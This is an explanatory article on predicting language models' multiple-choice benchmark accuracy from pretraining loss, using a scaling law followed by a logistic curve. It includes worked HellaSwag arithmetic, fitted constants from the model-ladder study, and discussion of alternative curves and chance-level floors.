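# Predicting multiple-choice accuracy from pretraining loss with a logistic curve

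## Loss, multiple-choice scoring and the two-step forecast

Forecasting multiple-choice accuracy from pretraining loss is a way to estimate how well a language model will do on a test before it is trained. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It learns to do this mainly in pretraining, the long first phase of training, when it practices predicting the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Loss measures how badly the model predicts, and it falls smoothly during pretraining. Accuracy, the share of questions the model answers correctly on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), changes much less regularly. On a multiple-choice benchmark, it stays near the score expected from random guessing for some time, then climbs and levels off, with noise throughout.

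Large models are expensive to train, so developers test their choices of data and design on small models and extrapolate. They want to extrapolate accuracy, because they use it to compare models, but loss follows simple equations and accuracy does not. Developers therefore often forecast the loss first and then convert it to accuracy with an S-shaped logistic curve.

### Tokens, loss and checkpoints

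A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a text, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product becomes tiny for long passages, so researchers take its logarithm, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Log-probabilities are zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means a more probable text.

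Loss is the same quantity with the sign reversed. If a model gave probability 1/2 to the token that in fact came next, its loss on that token is −log2(1/2), or 1 bit; if it gave 1/8, the loss is 3 bits. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, explains this number, the surprisal, as the minimum number of bits that can encode the token for someone who has the same model. Cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal. For a text of T tokens, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, write it in this form, averaged over the texts of a corpus:

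loss = (1/T) Σt −log p(token t | all tokens before t)

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this average. Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Some papers report perplexity, which is exp(loss) with the loss in nats and carries the same information.

Losses per token are hard to compare between models that use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. According to Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the Llama 3 tokenizer averages 3.94 characters of English per token, against 3.17 for the Llama 2 tokenizer. A model that predicted the same text equally well with the Llama 3 tokenizer would have a loss per token about 24% higher, because each token covers more text. Dividing the total loss by the length of the text in bytes avoids the problem and gives a loss in bits per byte (in plain English text,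 one character takes one byte).

A training run consists of thousands of steps, each updating the model's parameters on a new batch of text. Developers save copies of the parameters at intervals. These copies are called checkpoints, and the last one is the final checkpoint. Because each checkpoint is a working model, a single run provides a series of paired loss and accuracy measurements.

### Scoring one question

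HellaSwag is a benchmark of short scenes that break off mid-sentence, each with four possible endings. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses one of the benchmark's items as an example. A woman is outdoors with a bucket and a dog, and the dog is running around to escape its bath. The next sentence begins with "She", and the correct ending is C. The endings below come from HellaSwag, but the log-probabilities, in nats, are invented to show the arithmetic.

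| Ending | Log-probability | Characters | Log-probability per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. rinses the bucket off with soap and blow dry the dog's head. | −54.9 | 61 | −0.90 |
| B. uses a hose to keep it from getting soapy. | −43.0 | 43 | −1.00 |
| C. gets the dog wet, then it runs away again. | −32.3 | 43 | −0.75 |
| D. gets into a bath tub with the dog. | −29.8 | 35 | −0.85 |

The evaluation program gives the model the scene followed by one ending and records the probability of each token in that ending. It adds the logarithms of these probabilities to get the figure in the second column. The program then repeats this for the other three endings, and the model doesn't need to write anything at any point.

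D has the highest total, but it is also the shortest ending, and each additional token lowers the total. Dividing by the number of characters (counting the full stop and the leading space) removes most of the advantage of being short. C, the correct answer, then ranks first, so the model gets a point it would have missed on the raw totals.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a published standard for running such tests, compares four ways to handle this correction. One leaves the log-probability unchanged, one divides it by the number of tokens in the answer, and one divides it by the number of characters. The fourth, pointwise mutual information (PMI), subtracts the log-probability that the same answer has after the word "Answer:" with no question before it. PMI helps when an answer is an unusual phrase in any context, such as "Whirlpool bath" compared with "Bathtub". OLMES sets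 one method for each of ten benchmarks. These benchmarks supply nearly all the evidence on loss-to-accuracy curves in the two main studies.

| Benchmark | Subject | Options | Questions | Correction in OLMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57 academic and professional subjects | 4 | 14,042 | characters |
| HellaSwag | endings of everyday scenes | 4 | 10,042 | characters |
| ARC-Easy | school science | 4 (a few have 3 or 5) | 2,376 | characters |
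| ARC-Challenge | harder school science | 4 (a few have 3 or 5) | 1,172 | PMI |
| PIQA | physical common sense | 2 | 1,838 | characters |
| Social IQa | social situations | 3 | 1,954 | characters |
| CommonsenseQA | general common sense | 5 | 1,221 | PMI |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 4 | 500 | PMI |
| BoolQ | yes-or-no questions on a passage | 2 | 3,270 | none |
| WinoGrande | filling a blank in a sentence | 2 | 1,267 | none |

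OLMES puts five solved examples of the same task before each question, because a model fresh from pretraining may not otherwise infer what kind of text should follow. The wording around the question varies slightly between studies. Bhagia and colleagues label the dog item with "Question:" and "Answer:", while OLMES omits these labels for HellaSwag in this format to keep the task close to ordinary text prediction.

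Accuracy on a benchmark of M questions is then a simple count:

Acc = (1/M) × (number of questions on which the correct answer has the highest score)

### Validation loss, task loss and task cross-entropy

Three different quantities go by the name of loss in this literature, and papers may write L for any of them.

Validation loss is the cross-entropy loss described above, measured on general text that the developers kept out of training. It doesn't use multiple-choice questions or their answers. Bhagia and colleagues measure it on the validation part of C4, a public collection of web text, and call it LM loss. Developers still track it closely. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes it as a common measure for AI companies, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyse the values that OpenAI released for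 13 of its models. OpenAI measured those values on held-out text from its own code, so they are not comparable with a loss on web pages.

Task loss comes from the benchmark itself. It is the negative log-probability of the correct answer, per byte, averaged over the M questions:

task loss = (1/M) Σi [ −log2 P(correct answer i | question i) / bytes in correct answer i ]

In the invented example, the correct ending has a loss of 32.3 nats over 43 bytes, which is 0.75 nats or 1.08 bits per byte. This loss can be hard to distinguish from validation loss in papers. For example, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) describes its benchmark-specific loss as a pretraining validation loss on benchmark questions.

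Task cross-entropy brings in the wrong answers as well. Let ℓ(i,k) be the loss on answer k of question i, so that the dog item has the values 0.90, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.85. Then

task cross-entropy = (1/M) Σi [ ℓ(i,correct) + log Σk exp(−ℓ(i,k)) ]

The expression in brackets turns the four scores into shares that add up to 1 and takes the negative logarithm of the correct answer's share. For the dog item, that share is 28%, so the task cross-entropy is 1.27 nats. Equal shares of 25% would give log 4, or 1.39 nats.

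Suppose a later checkpoint gives ending D a higher score, −0.70 per character, and nothing else changes. D now outranks C, so the model gets the question wrong. Task cross-entropy rises from 1.27 to 1.31, but task loss stays the same because its formula includes only the correct answer. Accuracy also depends on the scores of the wrong answers. Bhagia and colleagues describe this dependence as a major challenge for forecasting, and it is the main reason to doubt in advance that a curve from task loss to accuracy should exist, though whether one does is largely an empirical question.

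### Ranked-answer and lettered formats

The dog example uses the ranked-answer format, in which the program scores each answer text separately. This format is also called cloze format or ranked classification. Gu and colleagues trace it to the evaluation of GPT-3 in 2020, when OpenAI's researchers found that the model got better results with it than with a list of the options.

In the lettered format, the prompt shows the scene, lists the four endings after the letters A to D, and stops at "Answer:". The program takes the most probable of the four letters as the model's choice. The letters are all equally long, so no correction for length is necessary.

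The two formats test somewhat different things. In the ranked-answer format, the model scores each answer without access to the others, so an option such as "none of the above" is meaningless. In the lettered format, it must connect the content of an answer to a symbol, which is a separate skill from knowing the answer. Small models mostly lack that skill and score near chance, so Bhagia and colleagues build their forecasts on the ranked-answer format. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* They recommend the ranked-answer format for smaller models and find the lettered format increasingly competitive for larger ones. They also test a hybrid that lists the options without letters and then scores the full answer texts.

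### The two steps

A scaling law is an equation, fitted to small training runs, that describes how a measurement changes as models grow. Step one of the two-step forecast is a scaling law for loss:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N stands for the model's parameter count and D for the size of its training data in tokens. Researchers estimate the other five symbols, all of them constants, from the small runs. The first term shrinks as the model gets larger, and the second as the training data increases. E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited, since no model can predict text perfectly. Rosenfeld and colleagues proposed this form for validation loss in 2020, as did Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022. Bhagia and colleagues assume that it also holds for task loss and task cross-entropy.

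The fitted constants for HellaSwag task loss are A = 11.23, α = 0.20, B = 60.37, β = 0.26 and E = 0.50. For a model with 190 million parameters trained on 3.8 billion tokens, the size term is about 0.25 and the data term about 0.19, which gives a loss of about 0.94 bits per byte. For 6.9 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion tokens, the terms shrink to about 0.12 and 0.03, and the loss is about 0.65, most of which is E, a constant that nobody can observe directly.

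Some studies replace N and D with training compute C, the number of arithmetic operations, which is roughly 6 × N × D. The equation becomes L(C) = A/C^α + E. This is simpler, but it gives the same loss for a large model trained on little data and a small model trained on a lot of data if both used the same compute, even though their actual losses may differ. This matters because developers now routinely overtrain, using far more data than the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues found best for a given amount of training compute. That ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter and is often called Chinchilla-optimal, after their model. Many developers exceed it because a small model trained for longer costs less to run afterwards.

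The second step converts loss into accuracy with the logistic curve Acc(L) = c + (u − c) / (1 + exp(k(L − L0))), which runs from a floor c at high loss to a ceiling u at low loss. To make a forecast, the researchers put the planned N and D into the first equation and the resulting loss into the second. A direct forecast instead fits accuracy to size, data or compute without predicting loss first. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compares the two approaches.

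### Origins of the method

The two-step forecast took its present form in 2024. In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, first circulated that year, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025) used a scaling law to predict validation loss on C4, then a curve to convert that loss into benchmark error. They trained 104 models, from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on three collections of web text. They judged error on single tasks hard to predict, so they forecast the average over 17 tasks on which at least one model of 154 million parameters had scored ten percentage points above chance. Their curve was an exponential, Err(L) = ε − κ exp(−γL), where ε, κ and γ are fitted constants. It flattens at high loss, where models guess, but unlike a logistic curve it does not flatten again at low loss.

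Meta's Llama 3 team wanted to predict the benchmark score of its flagship model, which has 405 billion parameters, but noted that existing scaling laws mostly predicted next-token loss. It changed both steps of the forecast, replacing validation loss with the loss on the correct answers of ARC-Challenge, and the exponential with a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). For step one, the team used small models, each trained with at most 10^22 operations, about 1/3,800 of the flagship's training compute. For step two, it added the older and larger Llama 2 models, which supplied points further along the curve. In doing so, it assumed that models with different training data and a different tokenizer lie on the same curve.

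Bhagia and colleagues (formally published in 2025) kept the Llama team's task loss and S-curve. To cover overtrained models, they went back to using parameter count N and training tokens D to predict task loss in the first step. They forecast each of eight benchmarks separately.

The procedure is now standard enough that other papers build on it or try to improve on it. *Item Response Scaling Laws* calls it the traditional approach. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a version of it, with loss measured in bits per byte, as the baseline for a new method. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) uses it to compare model architectures, fitting a separate S-curve for each of 17 tasks. The Llama team preferred task loss, but *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which compares ways of cleaning web text, converts validation loss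 to accuracy.

### The model-ladder study and DataDecide

Much of the detailed evidence on these curves comes from two studies at the Allen Institute for AI. The studies share several researchers and the OLMES benchmarks, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

In the model-ladder study, Bhagia and colleagues trained a "ladder" of small models with the same data mixture and general architecture as the large models whose scores they wanted to forecast. They trained each of four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters) on 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data, for a total of 16 runs. They saved a checkpoint every 200 steps in the 1x and 2x runs, every 500 steps in the 5x runs and every 1,000 steps in the 10x runs. They then fitted step two to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy from these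 checkpoints.

The targets were two of the institute's OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two targets combined. The 7B target has more than five times as many parameters as the largest ladder model and about 15 times as many training tokens as the longest ladder run, so step one has to extrapolate in both parameters and tokens. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ and WinoGrande out of their main forecasts because loss and accuracy were noisier on them than on the other eight benchmarks.

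In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how well small experiments identify the best training data for a larger model. They assembled 25 corpora from public collections such as C4, Dolma and FineWeb, varying the sources, the removal of duplicates and the quality filters. On each corpus they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds, which gave 1,050 models and more than 30,000 checkpoints. A seed fixes the random starting values of the parameters and the order of the data, so runs that differ only in their seed show how much of a result is due to chance. To save compute, they completed the runs for all three seeds only at the 1B size. At smaller sizes, they stopped the second and third runs at 25% of the compute budget.

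Every DataDecide model has the same planned ratio of 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. Model size and data therefore cannot vary independently, so DataDecide uses the simpler L(C) for step one. Its main measure is decision accuracy, the share of corpus pairs for which the forecast from smaller models correctly predicts which corpus gives the better 1B model. There are 25 corpora, which form 300 pairs, and the better model is the one with the higher average benchmark score over three seeds. A forecast can miss every score by several points and still have perfect decision accuracy if it ranks the corpora correctly.

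## The logistic curve from loss to accuracy

Step two of the forecast turns a loss into an accuracy with this formula:

Acc(L) = c + (u − c) / (1 + exp(k(L − L0)))

L can be validation loss or task loss. The four constants have separate jobs.

- The floor c is the accuracy at very high loss, where the exponential is huge and the fraction almost vanishes. In a fixed-floor logistic, researchers set c to chance accuracy before they fit anything else.
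- The ceiling u is the level that accuracy approaches at very low loss. It can lie below 1, because some benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys.
- The midpoint L0 is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between floor and ceiling. With a floor of 25% and a ceiling of 100%, that is 62.5%, not 50%.
- The steepness k determines how quickly the curve climbs. Accuracy goes from one tenth to nine tenths of the way up while loss falls by about 4.4/k.

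Sun, Tian and colleagues (2026) use this curve in *SuperValid*, with the floor set at chance and the ceiling at 1, and estimate only k and L0. They fit it to average scores on groups of related benchmarks and measure loss on synthetic text about the same subjects. Their mean squared error is 0.00151, which means a typical error of about four percentage points.

Rearranging the formula gives a simple check on the shape:

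ln((Acc − c) / (u − Acc)) = −k(L − L0)

If the logistic is right, plotting the left side against loss gives a straight line. This check works poorly near the floor because the transformation magnifies small fluctuations in accuracy there, and the logarithm is undefined for scores below c.

### Sign conventions

Most papers print the curve in another form:

Acc(L) = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L0))) + b

If k is positive, the minus sign inside the exponential makes the fraction grow with loss. Accuracy should fall as loss rises, so a must be negative. The ceiling is then b and the floor is a + b. In the notation used here, u = b and c = a + b, while k and L0 are unchanged.

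The same curve can also be written with a > 0 and k < 0, in which case b is the floor and a + b is the ceiling. A fitting program may return either version, depending on its starting values. Someone who sets b to 0.25 to fix the floor, but keeps k positive, fixes the ceiling at 25% instead.

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, call the four constants c, γ, l and d. Their c is the constant called a above, not a floor. They also invert the curve to find the loss that corresponds to a given score. In the notation used here, the inverse is L = L0 + (1/k) ln((u − Acc)/(Acc − c)).

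### A worked example

For HellaSwag, Bhagia and colleagues published the fit

Acc(L) = 0.99 − 0.73 / (1 + exp(−12.74(L − 0.77)))

with L as task loss in bits per byte. The ceiling is 0.99, the floor is 0.99 − 0.73 = 0.26, the steepness is 12.74 and the midpoint is 0.77.

At a loss of 0.90, k(L − L0) is 12.74 × 0.13, or 1.66, and its exponential is 5.24. Accuracy is therefore 0.26 + 0.73/6.24, or about 38%. At a loss of 0.77, the exponential is 1 and accuracy is 62.5%. At 0.60, the exponential is 0.115 and accuracy is 91.5%.

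On HellaSwag, the ladder models cover the lower bend and steep middle of the logistic curve, while the 7B target sits on the upper bend, which no ladder model reached. The fitted scaling law for task loss gives a final loss of about 0.94 for the smallest and shortest run and 0.73 for the largest and longest, which the curve converts to accuracies of about 33% and 71%. The target's loss of about 0.65 converts to 86%, though rounding in the published constants could shift that figure by about two percentage points. Bhagia and colleagues constrain the upper end of the curve with an artificial data point at zero loss and 100% accuracy.

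This is also why the fitted ceiling deserves little weight. It is 1.00 on the other seven benchmarks, but that is not a forecast of perfect scores for very large models, because loss cannot fall below the constant E from step one. For MMLU, E is 0.45, and the curve gives an accuracy of only about 77% at that loss. For HellaSwag, E is 0.50 and the accuracy there is about 97%.

### How much an error in loss matters

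The slope of the curve shows how far a small error in loss moves the forecast. Differentiating the formula gives

dAcc/dL = −(u − c) k e^z / (1 + e^z)², where z = k(L − L0)

At the midpoint, z is 0, so e^z is 1 and the last factor is 1/4. The slope there is −(u − c)k/4, which is the steepest on the curve. For HellaSwag, 0.73 × 12.74 / 4 is 2.3, so an error of 0.01 bits per byte in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by about 2.3 percentage points at the midpoint. The same error changes it by 0.9 points at a loss of 0.60, 1.3 points at 0.90, and 0.1 points at 1.10, where accuracy is close to chance.

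Applied to all eight fits from the ladder study, the formula gives quite different sensitivities:

| Benchmark | k | L0 | u − c | Points of accuracy per 0.01 of loss, at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 12.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 2.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 5.91 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 7.16 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 1.1 |
| MMLU | 4.83 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 4.31 | 1.08 | 0.79 | 0.9 |
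| ARC-Easy | 4.13 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.7 |
| PIQA | 5.03 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 2.21 | 1.13 | 0.86 | 0.5 |

Accuracy can be forecast well even when the curve is steep. HellaSwag has the steepest curve, yet it is among the benchmarks that the ladder predicts best, because step one predicts its loss very precisely.

CommonsenseQA has the opposite problem, because its fitted curve rises so gradually that loss would have to fall from about 2.1 to 0.14 for accuracy to go from one tenth to nine tenths of the way up. The ladder's final checkpoints only cover losses from about 1.7 to 1.1. The curve is nearly straight over that range, so the data are weak evidence about whether it is really S-shaped.

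### Why an S-shape is plausible

Bhagia and colleagues justify the curve by how models perform at its two ends. A weak model has a high task loss and accuracy near chance, while a strong model has a low task loss and an accuracy that levels off near 100%. Xiao and colleagues argue similarly that scores are bounded above and below and that a sigmoid is flat at both extremes. These arguments account for the flat ends and the rise between them, but many curves besides the logistic have that shape.

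A simple model of the questions explains more. Suppose that each question has its own threshold: the model guesses while its loss is above the threshold and answers correctly once its loss is below it. Take five questions with four options each and thresholds of 0.95, 0.80, 0.78, 0.74 and 0.60. A model with a loss of 0.77 has passed three of them, so its expected accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 × 3/5, or 70%. In general,

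Acc(L) = c + (u − c) × (share of thresholds that lie above L)

That share is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds, counted from the high end. The curve rises quickly where many thresholds lie close together and slowly where there are few. If most questions are moderately difficult, with some very easy and some very hard, the curve is S-shaped.

The accuracy curve is a logistic S only if the thresholds follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its mean is L0 and its standard deviation is about 1.81/k, or 0.14 bits per byte for HellaSwag. Nobody selects benchmark questions to meet this condition. A test made of one easy batch and one hard batch would produce two rises with a plateau between them, and a test with a long tail of hard questions would produce a curve that levels off slowly at the top.

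In a related approach, *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) treats a benchmark as a distribution of difficulty in which every question has equal weight. It estimates the difficulties with item response theory, a statistical method that infers them from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two models may score almost the same on a benchmark of mostly easy questions but clearly differ on harder ones. The paper also measures the largest gap between neighbouring difficulties. If these difficulties were loss thresholds, accuracy would stay constant while a model's loss crossed such a gap. The paper's difficulty scale is not a loss, but its approach still implies that replacing some of the questions can change the loss-to-accuracy curve even though the models stay the same.

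Real questions do not have such sharp thresholds. As in the dog example, a model can start getting a question wrong when a wrong answer overtakes the correct one. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* notes that OpenAI saw GPT-4's results on individual items change irregularly even where the overall trend was smooth. If the chance of a correct answer rises gradually on each question, the benchmark curve is an average of many gradual curves with different midpoints. That average is usually flatter than the individual curves, and it generally isn't logistic even if they all are. The paper leaves open how its accuracy formula relates to a mixture of easy and hard items.

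The logistic is therefore a convenient choice, and a close fit doesn't make it a law, because other S-curves fit about as well. If the thresholds followed a normal distribution with a suitable spread, the resulting curve would stay within one percentage point of the logistic everywhere. *EdgeBench* (2026), which tracks the progress of AI agents on long tasks over time, also finds that several S-curves fit its data almost equally well, so it chooses the one whose mechanism is most plausible.

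One of its candidates, the Gompertz curve, is asymmetric. It is steepest 37% of the way up, while a logistic is steepest halfway. The formula that *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* uses for direct forecasts, −log(accuracy) = A/C^α, is also a Gompertz curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Symmetry matters for a forecast because fitting a logistic mostly to the lower bend also determines the shape of the upper bend.

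### Other curves

Researchers have also used curves without a full S-shape. Each resembles the logistic over part of its range.

The exponential of Gadre and colleagues matches the lower bend. When loss is well above L0, the 1 in the denominator of the logistic hardly matters, and the formula becomes

Acc(L) ≈ c + (u − c) exp(−k(L − L0))

This is Gadre and colleagues' curve, written for accuracy instead of error. Since perplexity is exp(L), the curve is also a power law in perplexity. It has no upper bend, so accuracy rises faster and faster as loss falls. Gadre and colleagues fitted it to an average over 17 tasks. This may have helped the fit, because averaging tasks with different midpoints spreads out the thresholds and delays the levelling-off.

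Xuyang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found almost the same curve for programming in *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?*. They tested models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and found that the logarithm of a combined coding score falls roughly linearly as bits per character rise, with a correlation of −0.956. The score itself therefore falls roughly exponentially with loss, toward a floor of zero. That floor suits their tests because most require the model to write code, and guessing scores almost nothing. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025), a paper on memory-efficient fine-tuning, also derives its error law from Gadre and colleagues but replaces loss with compute.

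A straight line closely approximates the middle of the logistic curve. For HellaSwag, the tangent at the midpoint stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the curve between accuracies of 46% and 79%. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) claims a linear relationship in its title. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that such lines come from looking at a limited range of a curve, which is also what we would expect if the curve were logistic. Lines are still used as a simple baseline. For example, *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) uses least squares to fit a line that predicts the probability of a correct answer from the loss on a single prompt.

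The table below compares the HellaSwag logistic with the exponential that matches its lower bend and the line that touches its midpoint. An exponential or line fitted separately would have different constants and smaller errors over its own data, but outside that data it would be wrong in the same directions.

| Task loss | Logistic | Exponential | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 29.7% | 29.9% | 9.0% |
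| 0.90 | 37.7% | 39.9% | 32.3% |
| 0.80 | 55.6% | 75.8% | 55.5% |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 99.0% | 62.5% |
| 0.70 | 77.8% | above 100% | 78.8% |
| 0.60 | 91.5% | above 100% | 102.0% |

Task cross-entropy, which takes the wrong answers into account, called for a different curve. Bhagia and colleagues noticed that accuracy was closer to a straight line in this quantity than in task loss, so they wanted a line that bends only near the top. They chose the log-sigmoid. With T for task cross-entropy and m as a positive constant, it is

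Acc(T) = 1 − m log(1 + exp(k(T − T0)))

(They print it as 1 − a log σ(−k(T − T0)), where σ is the sigmoid function. The logarithm of a sigmoid is never positive, so a has to be negative there, or accuracy would exceed 100%.)

The curve levels off at 100% at low T, much as a logistic does, but at high T it becomes a straight line that eventually falls below chance. Bhagia and colleagues therefore fitted it only to checkpoints from the second half of each run. It predicted the two target models' accuracy from their true task cross-entropy with an average relative error of 2.75%, compared with 3.6% for the logistic in task loss. It did especially well on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA but worse on HellaSwag, where all the ladder's points lay on the straight part and gave no information about the bend.

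The disadvantage is that task cross-entropy varies over a very narrow range. On PIQA, which has two options, a task cross-entropy of 0.69 nats corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. Accuracy changes by roughly eight points for every 0.01 nats, so step one has to be extremely precise.

### Does the choice of curve matter?

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties* fitted both a line and a four-parameter logistic to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations, then used each to forecast larger runs. The logistic fit the smaller runs better, with an average R² (the share of variation that a fit accounts for) of 0.974 against 0.943 for the line. But its forecasts were no better, with a mean absolute error of 4.7 points against 4.4 for the line. Both forecasts also include the error from step one, which may hide a difference between the curves.

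*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) removed that complication by supplying the true validation loss. The paper describes logistic scaling laws as having "high bias and low expressivity", meaning that the formula is too rigid to fit individual tasks. But a more flexible formula did not reliably help. On the ten OLMES benchmarks, a broken neural scaling law, which allows a change of regime partway along the curve, had a smaller error than the logistic on four, including HellaSwag (2.9 points against 4.0), and a larger error on six, including ARC-Easy (6.5 against 5.0).

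One possible reason appears in their plots, where the logistic curve predicted too high an accuracy for a model with 150 million parameters and too low an accuracy for one with 1 billion. If models of different sizes have different accuracies at the same validation loss, no single curve can correctly predict accuracy from that loss for all of them.

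## Chance accuracy as the floor of the curve

A model whose answer scores are unrelated to which answers are correct gets about a quarter of the questions right on a four-option test, just as a person guessing would. This nominal chance accuracy is 1 divided by the number of options, averaged over the questions if the number varies. Once a model has no knowledge that helps it choose answers, loss can keep rising, but accuracy stays near chance. The logistic curve therefore flattens at high loss, and chance is the obvious value for its floor c.

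Bhagia et al. and Xiao et al. estimate c from the data along with the other three constants, while Sun et al. fix it at chance accuracy before fitting.

### Estimating the floor from the data

Estimating the floor requires measurements on the flat part of the curve, while estimating the steepness and midpoint requires measurements on the slope. Few studies have plenty of both. Most of the small models that Xiao and colleagues trained scored at chance on the downstream tasks, so they had to add well-trained open models to see any of the rise. On easier benchmarks, even the smallest models may already score above chance, in which case the floor has to be extrapolated.

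This extrapolation is unreliable because changes in the other constants can offset a change in the floor. For example, with the ceiling fixed at 100%, lowering the floor from 25% to 15% can be offset by lowering k from 6 to 5.15 and raising L0 from 0.80 to 0.85.

| Loss | Floor 25% | Floor 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 27.0% | 19.7% |
| 1.2 | 31.2% | 27.0% |
| 1.0 | 42.4% | 41.9% |
| 0.9 | 51.6% | 52.1% |
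| 0.8 | 62.5% | 62.9% |
| 0.7 | 73.4% | 73.1% |
| 0.5 | 89.4% | 88.0% |

The floors are ten points apart, but between losses of 1.0 and 0.7 the curves never differ by more than about 0.6 points, because the second curve rises more gradually and has its midpoint at a higher loss. On a benchmark of 1,200 questions, a single score in that range has a sampling error of about 1.4 points, so it would be hard to tell the curves apart even with scores from a long series of checkpoints.

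At a loss of 0.5, which a large target model might reach, the two forecasts differ by 1.4 points. A badly wrong floor therefore changes the forecast only modestly here, partly because the curves share a ceiling. If the ceiling is also a free parameter, the same data are compatible with a wider range of forecasts.

### The floors in the ladder study

The table compares nominal chance with the floors that Bhagia and colleagues fitted. The fourth column gives the accuracy calculated from their equations for the smallest and shortest run, using step one to predict the loss and the step-two curve to convert it to accuracy. This shows roughly how close the data come to the floor, although earlier checkpoints come somewhat closer. The last column gives the standard error of a score from random guessing, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is nominal chance and n is the number of questions.

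| Benchmark | Nominal chance | Fitted floor | Smallest run, on the curve | Sampling error at chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 26% | 27% | 0.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 26% | 33% | 0.4 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 25% | 22% | 24% | 1.3 points |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 21% | 24% | 1.9 points |
| ARC-Easy | 25% | 35% | 43% | 0.9 points |
| Social IQa | 33% | 40% | 42% | 1.1 points |
| PIQA | 50% | 54% | 61% | 1.2 points |
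| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 14% | 34% | 1.1 points |

MMLU and HellaSwag, by far the largest benchmarks, have floors within about one percentage point of chance. The other benchmarks' floors match chance less closely, and not all for the same reason.

The CommonsenseQA floor of 14% looks like an artefact of extrapolation. It lies 20 points below the smallest run's final score, and there is no obvious reason why guessing among five options should score only 14%. This fit also has the lowest steepness of the eight, which is the trade-off from the example above. If we fix the floor at 20% and keep the curve's accuracy unchanged at losses of 1.67 and 1.10, the ends of the final checkpoints' range, the steepness rises from 2.2 to 2.6. The forecast at a loss of 0.76, roughly the loss predicted for the 7B target in step one, then rises by about 1.5 points.

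Social IQa is different because the data almost reach the fitted floor. The smallest run ends at about 42% accuracy, nine points above nominal chance, where the curve is already nearly flat, so the high floor reflects the measured accuracy of weak models.

### Nominal and measured chance

One way to check the floor is to test models too small to have learned much. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a team at Apple trained ten models with fewer than 10^17 operations each and used their average accuracy as the floor. With scores corrected for answer length, the floor was 29.1% on ARC-Easy, 21.5% on ARC-Challenge, 30.4% on SciQ (a set of four-option science questions), 53% on PIQA and 25.2% on HellaSwag.

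The four benchmarks that also appear in the ladder study show the same pattern there: ARC-Easy and PIQA have floors above nominal chance, ARC-Challenge has one below it, and HellaSwag's is close to 25%. The two groups used different training data, so this agreement is fairly good evidence that the benchmarks themselves cause the deviations. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because the average of ten models guessing independently on ARC-Easy would have a sampling error of about 0.3 points, and the measured value is four points above 25%. Some of that gap could still come from knowledge, since even a tiny trained model has learned which words are common.

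The correction for answer length is one possible cause of such deviations. An untrained model gives nearly the same probability to every token in its vocabulary, so the log-probability of an answer depends almost entirely on its number of tokens. Without a correction, the program picks the answer with the fewest tokens. If it divides the log-probability by the number of characters, it picks the answer with the most characters per token, which favours long words that the tokenizer keeps whole. Neither choice is random, so the floor is above nominal chance if correct answers have the favoured property more often than wrong ones, and below it if they have it less often.

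Dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens gives an untrained model's answers nearly equal scores, and so does scoring by pointwise mutual information (PMI). The model's choice then depends on tiny differences, which is closer to random guessing. A floor measured with one scoring method may therefore be wrong for another.

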